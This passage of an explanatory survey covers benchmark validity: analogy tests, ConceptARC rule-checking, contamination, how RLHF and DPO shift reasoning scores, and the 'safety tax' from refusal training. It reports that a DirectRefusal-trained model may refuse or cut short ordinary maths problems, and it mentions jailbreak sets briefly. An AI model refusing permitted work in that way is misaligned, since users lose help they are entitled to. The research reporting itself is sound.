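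They also tried to predict each family's scores from the other five families. Adding commonsense scores to size and the three control tests considerably improved the predictions for False Beliefs and TRIP. For TRIP, the share of variation explained rose from about 4% to 45%. The commonsense benchmarks therefore seem to contain some useful information about these two tasks, though with six families this is only suggestive.

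The models date from 2022 to 2024. The nine from the Pythia and OPT families are base models and the other 14 are instruction-tuned, so differences between families are mixed up with the effects of tuning. The study can show how well a benchmark ranks different models, but not how well it measures changes in one model after tuning.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

The debate over abstract reasoning has centred more on whether models depend on familiar material than on faulty questions. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) gives an example in which *abc* changes to *abd* and the solver has to change *pqrs*. The usual answer is *pqrt*, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. A solver could also answer *pqrd*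 if they took the rule to be "replace the last letter with *d*".

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people, without being shown any solved examples. They saw this as a sign of a general ability to reason by analogy. But the ordinary alphabet appears throughout GPT-3's training data, which may also contain similar puzzles. So Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried variants less likely to be in the training data, including sequences with larger gaps between letters, such as *a c e g*. They concluded that the evidence might not support the claim about GPT-3. They also gave the variants to people, mainly to confirm that the problems were reasonable.

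Critics also rearranged the alphabet. Suppose *e* and *m* trade places, so the new alphabet begins *a b c d m f* and later runs *j k l e n*. If *bcd* changes to *bcm*, then *jkl* should change to *jke*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *jkm*. The rule is still "replace the last letter with the next one", so someone who understands it only needs to consult the new order.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve problems with rearranged alphabets.

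The dispute is hard to settle partly because these problems demand more than analogy. A model might understand the rule but lose its place in an unfamiliar list of letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compares people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rearranged alphabets and on alphabets made of symbols. To try to separate such errors from failures of analogy, it also checks whether the models understood the basics of the new alphabets. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the critics' finding that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that made no difference to people.

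That is good evidence that those models solved the problems less flexibly than people do. It is weaker evidence that they could not form analogies at all, because a model can pass a simple check on the new alphabet and still make mistakes when it has to use that alphabet and apply a rule at the same time. These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models still have the weakness.

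### Right answers for the wrong reasons on ConceptARC

A correct grid in an ARC-AGI puzzle doesn't show which rule the solver used. ConceptARC consists of simpler puzzles in the same format, grouped under 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) introduced these puzzles and reported that people did much better on them than any program tested. This is no longer true, at least when the model receives the puzzles as text. In later experiments by Beger and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the 480 test items, compared with 73% for people.

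Beger and colleagues, who include ConceptARC's lead designer, also asked each model to state its rule and sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples through some other pattern, and incorrect rules didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 produced essentially that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fit the examples by chance, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to find the colour in the middle, but two models got the right answer with a rule about how often each colour appeared.

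About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The models in this comparison could run Python code, which slightly lowered o3's accuracy, to 75.6%. So o3 both solved the puzzle and stated the intended rule on roughly 55% of the items.

The comparison with people is less secure than the one between accuracy and stated rules. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was unclear or missing, so the researchers could not classify it. If all of these rules had been unintended, the human figure would have risen to 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. People also saw pictures while the models read grids of digits, and people might use numerical shortcuts too if they had to work from digits.

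The rule a model states may also not be the one it followed. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the stated rule matched the answer grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined. On a subset of 48 items, each model's stated rule fell into the same group in all three runs only about 55% of the time, though the overall percentages were stable.

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run code, it produced the correct grid on 29.2% of the items but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. It often worked out the rule but produced the wrong grid, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image.

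These rule comparisons cover only models from 2025, but Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of the later GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Its average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so part of GPT-5.2's score depended on the usual digits. Beger and colleagues attribute this to training on ARC puzzles, but symbols may also be harder to process because the tokeniser can split or join them differently. Newer models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in the summer of 2026, far higher than GPT-5.2, but we can't tell from scores with the usual digits whether models still depend on them.

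Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency instead of stated rules. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, up from three in the original. The best of eight openly available reasoning models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model either knew a puzzle's rule or didn't, the last two figures would both be near 63%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies in between, so the model seems to have mastered some rules, and either applied others unreliably or found rules that worked for only some grids. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of this, because at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. The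 model was also much better at finding centres (83%) than at counting (33%) or judging whether things were the same (36%).

The researchers then looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when the puzzles looked different. This suggests that the models had formed some abstract categories, although not quite the ones ConceptARC lists. Mondorf and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the models use these representations to solve the puzzles.

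### Contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the data a model trained on. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. If it has memorised a share *c* of the questions and solves a share *a* of the rest, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of a benchmark's questions and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 64%. Researchers can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from memory, so they need other evidence.

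Evaluators can search a model's training data for benchmark questions, but only if the developer has published the data, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo 3. A simple search can also miss a paraphrase or a translation. Keeping test answers secret can keep them out of training data, but this helps only if evaluators use the test set. HellaSwag's test answers are withheld for this purpose, but most researchers report scores on the public validation set.

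Another method is to write new questions of the same kind. The eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new puzzles. Memorisation could explain some of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to show the count as coloured stripes over the original grid, which may be harder than drawing a separate bar. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, so any contamination did not greatly favour one of them.

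Researchers can also change the surface of a question without changing its solution, as in WinoWhat's paraphrases or tests that replace the symbols in ARC-AGI. A lower score shows that the original form helped the model. It doesn't prove that the model had seen those particular questions, because a common format or phrase can also help.

Chizhov and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the choices that stayed the same when HellaSwag's passages were removed. They compared validation questions with near-duplicates in HellaSwag's training set. If the models had been remembering these near-duplicates, the questions with unchanged choices should have resembled them more closely, but there was no significant difference. The models also often repeated wrong choices, which they couldn't have learned from the answer key. This is stronger evidence against contamination for small models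 than for large ones. Llama 3.2 1B repeated a wrong choice on 26% of the questions, but Qwen 2.5 32B did so on only 3% when it generated its answers. Neither check rules out that a model had seen the validation questions themselves.

### Measuring change with a flawed test

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use HellaSwag in its current form. There is still a reasonable case for using it to compare one model before and after tuning. Both tests contain the same questions, with the same errors and implausible options. If these flaws add 20 points to both scores, the difference between the scores stays the same. Memorising questions in pretraining doesn't affect the difference either, provided the model still remembers them after tuning.

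GoldenSwag gives this defence some support. It dropped 85% of HellaSwag's questions but ranked models in much the same order, so the flaws evidently didn't change the overall ranking much. But those models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and their scores differ by far more than the few points that tuning often adds or removes.

The defence also assumes that tuning leaves the effect of the flaws unchanged. In symbols, if *R* is the part of the score that comes from reasoning about the passage and *F* is the part that comes from the flaws, then

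change in score = change in *R* + change in *F*

Tuning a model to write polished answers could make it assign lower probabilities to clumsy sentences. It would then reject more of HellaSwag's clumsily written wrong endings and score higher without understanding everyday events any better. Including benchmark questions in the tuning data would also raise only the score measured after tuning. HellaSwag's flaws don't affect all models equally. On GoldenSwag, the smaller models scored lower than on HellaSwag, and the larger ones scored higher.

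A developer can check part of this by also scoring the model without the passages, before and after tuning. If HellaSwag accuracy falls by three points both with and without the passages, the model has probably changed how it judges the endings themselves. If accuracy falls only with the passages, the model has more likely become worse at using them.

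## What has preference tuning done to reasoning scores?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published experiments on RLHF, with nearly opposite results for benchmark scores. OpenAI's models lost accuracy on HellaSwag unless the researchers kept training them on ordinary text as well, while Anthropic's larger models scored higher after RLHF. Later experiments with DPO have also found gains and losses, sometimes for the same model on different tests. Most of the large changes depend on what the model had learned before tuning and on how the evaluator asked the questions.

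### OpenAI's losses on HellaSwag

Ouyang and colleagues worked with GPT-3 at three sizes and tested four versions of each. One was the original model, and another had only gone through SFT on answers written by hired labellers. The other two had gone through RLHF, one of them with pretraining text mixed into the training. OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the mixed version. These are the zero-shot accuracies on HellaSwag, in per cent:

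| Version | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 78.1 |
| SFT only | 52.8 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| RLHF | 50.7 | 64.6 | 74.3 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 55.2 | 69.0 | 80.7 |

Plain RLHF lowered the largest model's score by 3.8 points, or about 380 of the 10,042 questions. The standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain the loss. The smaller models lost 4.2 and 2.7 points. Badly formatted answers can't explain these losses either, because the models didn't write anything; the researchers compared the four endings by their mean log-probability per token.

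The last column shows a drop of 2.8 points for SFT and 3.8 for RLHF. The 3.8 points can't be divided between the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning, because the RLHF models did not start from the SFT model in the table. That model went through the labellers' answers 16 times. The researchers started RLHF from a different model, which went through the answers twice and also trained on some pretraining text. Their results table doesn't include that starting model.

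On 104 Winograd schema questions, the largest model's score fell from 79.8% to 65.4% after plain RLHF when the prompt contained solved examples. That drop amounts to 15 questions, and the standard error is about four points, so the contrast with the HellaSwag result may be smaller than it looks. Without examples in the prompt, the model answered six fewer questions correctly after RLHF.

The same training that lowered a commonsense score raised the score on a test of textual entailment, in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether a conclusion follows from it. In one item, the passage says that a magnetic train system seems technically ready for commercial use, and the model must decide whether this implies that the system is in commercial use. The largest GPT-3 scored 56.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the RLHF version scored 70.4%. With 277 questions,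 the standard error is about three points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

The mixed version of RLHF adds a term to what the training tries to maximise:

average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) ] + γ × average of log π(*z*)

Here *x* is a customer's prompt, *y* is the model's answer, and *r* is the reward model's score for that answer. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The β term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last term is new, and rewards the model for still being able to predict *z*, a piece of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

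For the mixed version of RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining texts for every answer the model wrote. At each step, they calculated one adjustment to the model from the answers and another from the pretraining texts, multiplied the second by γ, and applied both. They set γ to 27.8, whereas it is zero in plain RLHF.

With this mixing, the largest model scored 6.4 points higher on HellaSwag than with plain RLHF and 2.6 points higher than GPT-3, so the alignment tax became a gain. Both RLHF versions began from the same model, so comparing them is a fair test of the mixing. The gain over GPT-3 was 1.7 points at 6 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion it was 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Labellers liked the mixed models' answers about as much as those of the plain RLHF models.

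The mixed model's gain over GPT-3 on HellaSwag is harder to interpret than its recovery of the lost score. The mixed model was trained on more pretraining text than GPT-3, and HellaSwag is close to the pretraining task, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. Testing this would require a GPT-3 model trained on the same extra text without RLHF, which the results table doesn't include.

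A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point did not work as well. In a trial with the smallest model, the researchers raised the penalty coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The model still showed losses on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension, and its reward fell sharply. This makes sense if the damage occurs on text unlike the customers' prompts, since the penalty applies only to answers to those prompts.

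Even with mixing, further training could still lower the scores. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them. Later remedies included averaging the weights from before and after tuning and selecting the preference data.

### Why the DROP score stayed low

DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with details in a paragraph. One paragraph gives the percentage of a city's residents in each age group, and the question is which group is the second largest. The answer is "25 to 44". The mixed version of the largest model stayed far below GPT-3 on this test when it had no examples:

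| Version, 175 billion parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| SFT only | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| RLHF | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 15.2 | 33.3 |

These figures are F1 scores, which measure how well the words of the model's answer match those of the key. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the key and *R* is the share of the key's words that are in the answer, then

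F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct answer is "25 to 44", a model that writes exactly that gets an F1 score of 1. If it writes "Residents aged 25 to 44", three of its five words match, so precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. A twelve-word sentence containing the correct phrase gets only 0.40. A model can identify the right age group and still lose more than half the credit by answering in a full sentence, as assistants usually do.

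The few-shot scores suggest that the tuned models often lost points because their answers were too long. Four solved passages in the prompt show the model that answers should be short. With these examples, the mixed model's deficit shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.9, and the SFT model goes from 11.7 points below GPT-3 to slightly above it. Neither model could have improved this way if tuning had destroyed its ability to read a paragraph and compare numbers.

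The plain RLHF model, however, still scores 7.5 points below GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, so answer length probably isn't the whole explanation. On HellaSwag, the largest plain RLHF model also scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 in the few-shot test, nearly as large a gap as in the zero-shot test.

### Anthropic's gains for larger models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the question in models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the model away from it. The experiment therefore combined preference tuning for helpfulness with some safety tuning.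 Unlike OpenAI, the researchers didn't first train on written example answers or mix pretraining text into the RLHF.

Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks: HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, both parts of AI2 ARC, MMLU, the word-prediction test Lambada and the trivia test TriviaQA. Small models did worse after RLHF, a decline the paper describes as severe "alignment taxes". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models zero-shot and about as well few-shot. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve.

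Comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores helps separate gains in reasoning from gains in answer format. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of the questions but, without examples, gives only 80% of its answers in a usable form. It scores 56% zero-shot and 70% once examples have shown it the form. If tuning teaches it only the form, it scores 70% on both tests. Anthropic found this pattern in its larger models, where RLHF raised zero-shot scores but left few-shot scores unchanged. The most likely explanation is that RLHF made the models better at recognising what kind of answer a question called for, but didn't change their ability to work it out.

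A test on programming problems supports this. RLHF raised the larger models' scores as well, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. But a base model given a suitable prompt, including a couple of code examples, did slightly better than the RLHF model.

It is less clear why small models' scores fell. Bai and colleagues mention that they collected the feedback in conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. The question format may also have mattered, because they listed the answer options in the prompt, which they say tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They also warn that studying alignment only on small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

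The two companies' results conflict most directly on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's plain RLHF lowered the score at every size and Anthropic's raised it for the larger models. One possible reason is the question format. OpenAI scored each ending separately, which resembles pretraining, while Anthropic showed its models the options side by side, which is closer to the user requests that RLHF trains on. The companies also used different base models, feedback and preparation before RLHF, and no experiment has varied these one at a time across the two set-ups.

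### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much stronger model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, most of them designed for people, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the tuning had not substantially changed the model's abilities.

A difference of 0.3 points agrees with Anthropic's finding that large models lose little. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the exams also test a lot of knowledge and gains on some exams can offset losses on others in the average. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training details, so outsiders can't tell whether mixing in pretraining text prevented a loss or whether there would have been no loss anyway.

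### DPO from two starting points

DPO makes it easier to run such experiments on open models. For each pair of answers, it compares how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model:

margin = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

The loss for the pair is −log σ(β × margin), where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)). The loss falls as the margin grows. If the chosen answer becomes twice as probable as under the reference model and the rejected answer half as probable, the margin is log 4, or about 1.39.

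Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed TR-DPO, a "trust region" variant of DPO that updates the reference model during training, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. The method either blends the current model into the reference at every step or replaces the reference with the current model at regular intervals. This is meant to stop the model from getting worse as it moves far from where it began.

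They tested ordinary DPO and TR-DPO on Llama 3 8B from two starting points: the base model after SFT on about 200,000 conversations, and the Instruct model, which Meta had already tuned. The table gives accuracy in per cent on questions from MixEval, which draws on many existing benchmarks. The TR-DPO columns are for the version that replaces the reference model at intervals.

| Benchmark | Base + SFT | then DPO | then TR-DPO | Instruct | then DPO | then TR-DPO |
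|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 32.8 | 62.3 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| AI2 ARC | 82.4 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 93.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| PIQA | 81.9 | 78.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Social IQa | 64.5 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.0 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K | 55.2 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 |

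The SFT model gained 29.5 points on HellaSwag with DPO and 33.8 with TR-DPO. But its starting score of 32.8% was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it can't reflect what the model knew. In tests by Gu and colleagues, its base model scored 81.8% when they compared the text of the endings and 63.8% when they compared letters. MixEval uses its own selection of questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but DPO appears to have brought the model back to about its base version's score on letters. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gain to similar instruction formats in the preference data.

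The Instruct model had less of this left to learn, and its results are mixed. After ordinary DPO it gained 7.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard but lost 4.4 on AI2 ARC, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 6.5 on GSM8K. The GSM8K loss resembles the 8.6 points that the Llama 3.1 Instruct model lost in the worked example of an alignment tax near the start. TR-DPO avoided the loss on AI2 ARC and reduced the losses on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. However, the Instruct model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 61.0% to 51.6% after TR-DPO, while it rose to 65.2% after ordinary DPO.

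Several of these changes are based on very few questions. The AI2 ARC percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 91, so the 4.4-point loss was apparently four questions. The starting score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the loss could easily be chance. The HellaSwag percentages fit a set of 308 questions, of which the model got 101 right before DPO and 192 afterwards, a gain too large to be chance.

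Scores on WinoGrande and the science test GPQA are always 0%, 25% or 50%, which suggests that each test used only four questions. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe slight declines on both and suggest that alignment may give less priority to factual recall. However, a change in the answer to one question is enough to produce such a decline, so these results are weak evidence that alignment had any effect.

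The two halves of the experiment differed in their preference data as well as their starting models. The SFT model trained on preference pairs from a public collection. The Instruct model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a ranking model chose the best and worst to form its pairs. This difference could partly explain the mixed results. The experiment is still good evidence that a gain measured on a lightly tuned model doesn't carry over to one that already answers questions well.

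### A gain from the benchmarks' own answers

One of the clearest rises after DPO was in a very small model, with 551 million parameters. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) tuned the model in stages and tested it after each one. Its average score on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande, both parts of AI2 ARC, PIQA and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) was 42.2% before SFT, 53.0% after SFT and 57.1% after DPO. All seven scores rose in the DPO stage, with gains ranging from 2.2 points on HellaSwag to 7.2 on OpenBookQA.

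This gain does not contradict Anthropic's finding that alignment training lowers small models' scores, because only some of the preference pairs recorded human preferences. Those came from general collections of rated answers. The researchers made other pairs from the datasets behind the benchmarks, with the correct option as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one. These pairs teach the model to choose the right answer to a HellaSwag or PIQA question, much as RoBERTa learned from tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions in 2019. The gain therefore shows that DPO is an effective way to train a model on a task, but it provides little evidence about tuning on human preferences.

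The researchers also trained a small component, a "preference head", which reads the network's internal state and scores each candidate answer. When they chose answers by this score instead of by probability, the average rose again, to 60.2%. HellaSwag rose from 44.8% to 59.4%, while PIQA fell from 72.4% to 68.8%. The head had also learned from the benchmarks' datasets, so it may have added some skill of its own. Still, the rest of the network was the same in both tests, and changing how answers were chosen moved the HellaSwag score by more than 14 points, far more than the DPO stage had.

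Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also tested models they had not tuned themselves, from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family. On the same seven tests, the version with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 53.1% as a base model and 49.7% as a chat model. With 1.8 billion parameters, the averages were 62.5% and 61.7%. The loss is smaller for the larger model, as in Anthropic's experiment, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The differences also reflect all of Alibaba's tuning, including SFT, so they can't be attributed to preference tuning alone.

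### Newer models and abstract puzzles

Measuring each training stage separately has become more important since developers began to add reasoning training. For example, a hypothetical model might score 40% on a mathematics test after pretraining, 62% after SFT, 60% after DPO and 78% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a 38-point gain but not the two-point drop from preference tuning.

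Researchers can check for such a loss by comparing Olmo 3's intermediate versions, but training on its pairs of large-model and small-model answers can improve reasoning as well as behavior. A rise after DPO would then partly resemble the rise in the 551-million-parameter model, whose pairs also contained information about which answer was right.

There is much less evidence on abstract reasoning than on common sense. BIG-Bench Hard scores rose after DPO from both of Llama 3's starting points, but the published averages combine the benchmark's formal tasks with its other tasks. None of the experiments described here included ARC-AGI, and the commercial models on its leaderboard had already been tuned.

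The experiments also include no models newer than 2024. They can't show whether preference tuning still changes the scores of the strongest models of 2026, which get far more reasoning training and score close to the maximum on many of these tests.

### The results side by side

The scores below are zero-shot percentages unless marked otherwise in the table. The exceptions are the MixEval, GPT-4 and seven-test results, which use each study's own set-up. DROP scores are F1.

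| Starting model | Size (parameters) | Method | Benchmark | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | SFT and RLHF | HellaSwag | 54.9 → 50.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | SFT and RLHF | HellaSwag | 78.1 → 74.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | the same, with pretraining text | HellaSwag | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | the same, with pretraining text | DROP | 27.5 → 15.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | the same, with pretraining text | DROP, few-shot | 35.3 → 33.3 |
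| Anthropic's base models | small | RLHF, helpful and harmless | mean of seven tests | fell |
| Anthropic's base models | 13 and 52 billion | RLHF, helpful and harmless | mean of seven tests | rose (few-shot: level) |
| GPT-4 base | not published | tuning including RLHF | multiple-choice exams | 73.7 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 after SFT | 8 billion | DPO | HellaSwag (MixEval) | 32.8 → 62.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | DPO | AI2 ARC (MixEval) | 93.4 → 89.0 |
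| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | DPO | BIG-Bench Hard (MixEval) | 81.0 → 88.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | DPO | GSM8K (MixEval) | 86.5 → 80.0 |
| Small model after SFT | 551 million | DPO, partly on benchmark answers | mean of seven tests | 53.0 → 57.1 |
| Qwen1.5 base | 0.5 billion | all of the chat tuning | mean of seven tests | 53.1 → 49.7 |
| Qwen1.5 base | 1.8 billion | all of the chat tuning | mean of seven tests | 62.5 → 61.7 |

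## What has safety tuning done to reasoning scores?

Reasoning models' losses from safety tuning have ranged from nothing measurable to about half their score. In the experiment that introduced the term "safety tax", one set of 1,000 safety examples lowered a model's average by 31 points, and another set lowered it by 7. Later experiments made models much safer with an average loss of about one point. The experiments differ in the content of the safety examples and in how much the training changed the model, and some of the reported losses are small enough that they could be due to chance.

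### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it from an Instruct model in Alibaba's Qwen family, using supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions. That training raised the share of harmful answers on a set of harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Huang and colleagues tried to bring this rate back down with SFT on two sets of 1,000 examples. Both sets pair harmful requests with refusals, but the reasoning before the refusal differs. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled themselves, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing set, it runs to several paragraphs. For a request for classified information about FBI investigations, it covers why someone might ask, what the law says, what harm an answer could do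 and how to decline politely. They trained the model on each set for five epochs, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end GPUs.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
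| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than the original Qwen model had before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered the scores much less.

The safety figures somewhat favour DirectRefusal because its training requests and the 1,000 test questions both come from a collection called BeaverTails. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful, using a strict standard. One test question asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. After long reasoning, s1.1-32B found one. The SafeChain version wrongly concluded that none existed, but the judge still marked its answer as harmful because it listed other swear words.

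### Which of the losses could be chance?

On AIME 2024, the SafeChain version solved 9 of the 30 problems, compared with 12 before tuning. That is a loss of 10 points, with a standard error of about 12 points. On GPQA, it solved 14 fewer of the 198 questions, a loss of 7 points with a standard error of about 5 points. Either loss could be due to chance. On MATH-500, it solved 21 fewer of the 500 questions, a loss of 4.2 points, which is a little over twice the standard error.

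The three tests contain 728 questions in total. The model answered 586 correctly before SafeChain and 548 afterwards, a loss of 5.2 points with a standard error of about 2.2. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, although the size of the loss is uncertain. The published loss of 7.1 points is larger because it gives each test equal weight, so three fewer correct AIME answers account for nearly half of it.

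The drop in accuracy after DirectRefusal training is far too large to be chance. On MATH-500 alone, the model answered 214 fewer questions correctly. The training had taught it to think for a single sentence and then refuse. If it did the same with a mathematics problem, it would get no credit even if it could still solve the problem. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the model refused test questions or how long its solutions were, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from refusals or hasty answers and how much from a loss of mathematical ability.

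They also report only one result for each combination of model and safety data. Training the same model again with the examples in a different order might give a somewhat different score, and the standard errors above don't include this variation.

### Does a safer model always reason worse?

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models of the same size, testing both only on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to reason from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and LIMO learned from a small set of selected solutions.

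| Model | GPQA before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain | Harmful answers before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

From these results they conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety, at least when safety tuning follows reasoning training. The DirectRefusal results fit this conclusion, since all three models became much safer and lost at least 14 points. The SafeChain results do not fit it, since LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA without becoming safer, while the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly and its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points.

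Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled what the model would have written itself. Its safety gain was also small, which they take as a sign that the trade-off still holds. But LIMO's safety gain was even smaller, and its reasoning loss was the largest of the three.

SafeChain reported that its data made models safer and raised reasoning scores on some benchmarks. This is compatible with findings that safety data lowers reasoning scores, because a safety dataset can lower one model's score by several points and barely affect another's.

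### STAR-1 and a smaller loss

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, created another set of 1,000 safety examples, in which the reasoning refers to a written policy. They built it as follows:

1. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers wrote a policy for each category, with rules for responding.
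3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request together with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
4. GPT-4o rated each result from 0 to 10 for safety, for using the right policy and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 results received full marks on all three.
5. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They tuned five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on this set, again with five epochs of SFT. The safety score is the average share of safe responses across four sets of harmful requests. One of these sets consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The reasoning score is the average across AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (a programming test) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

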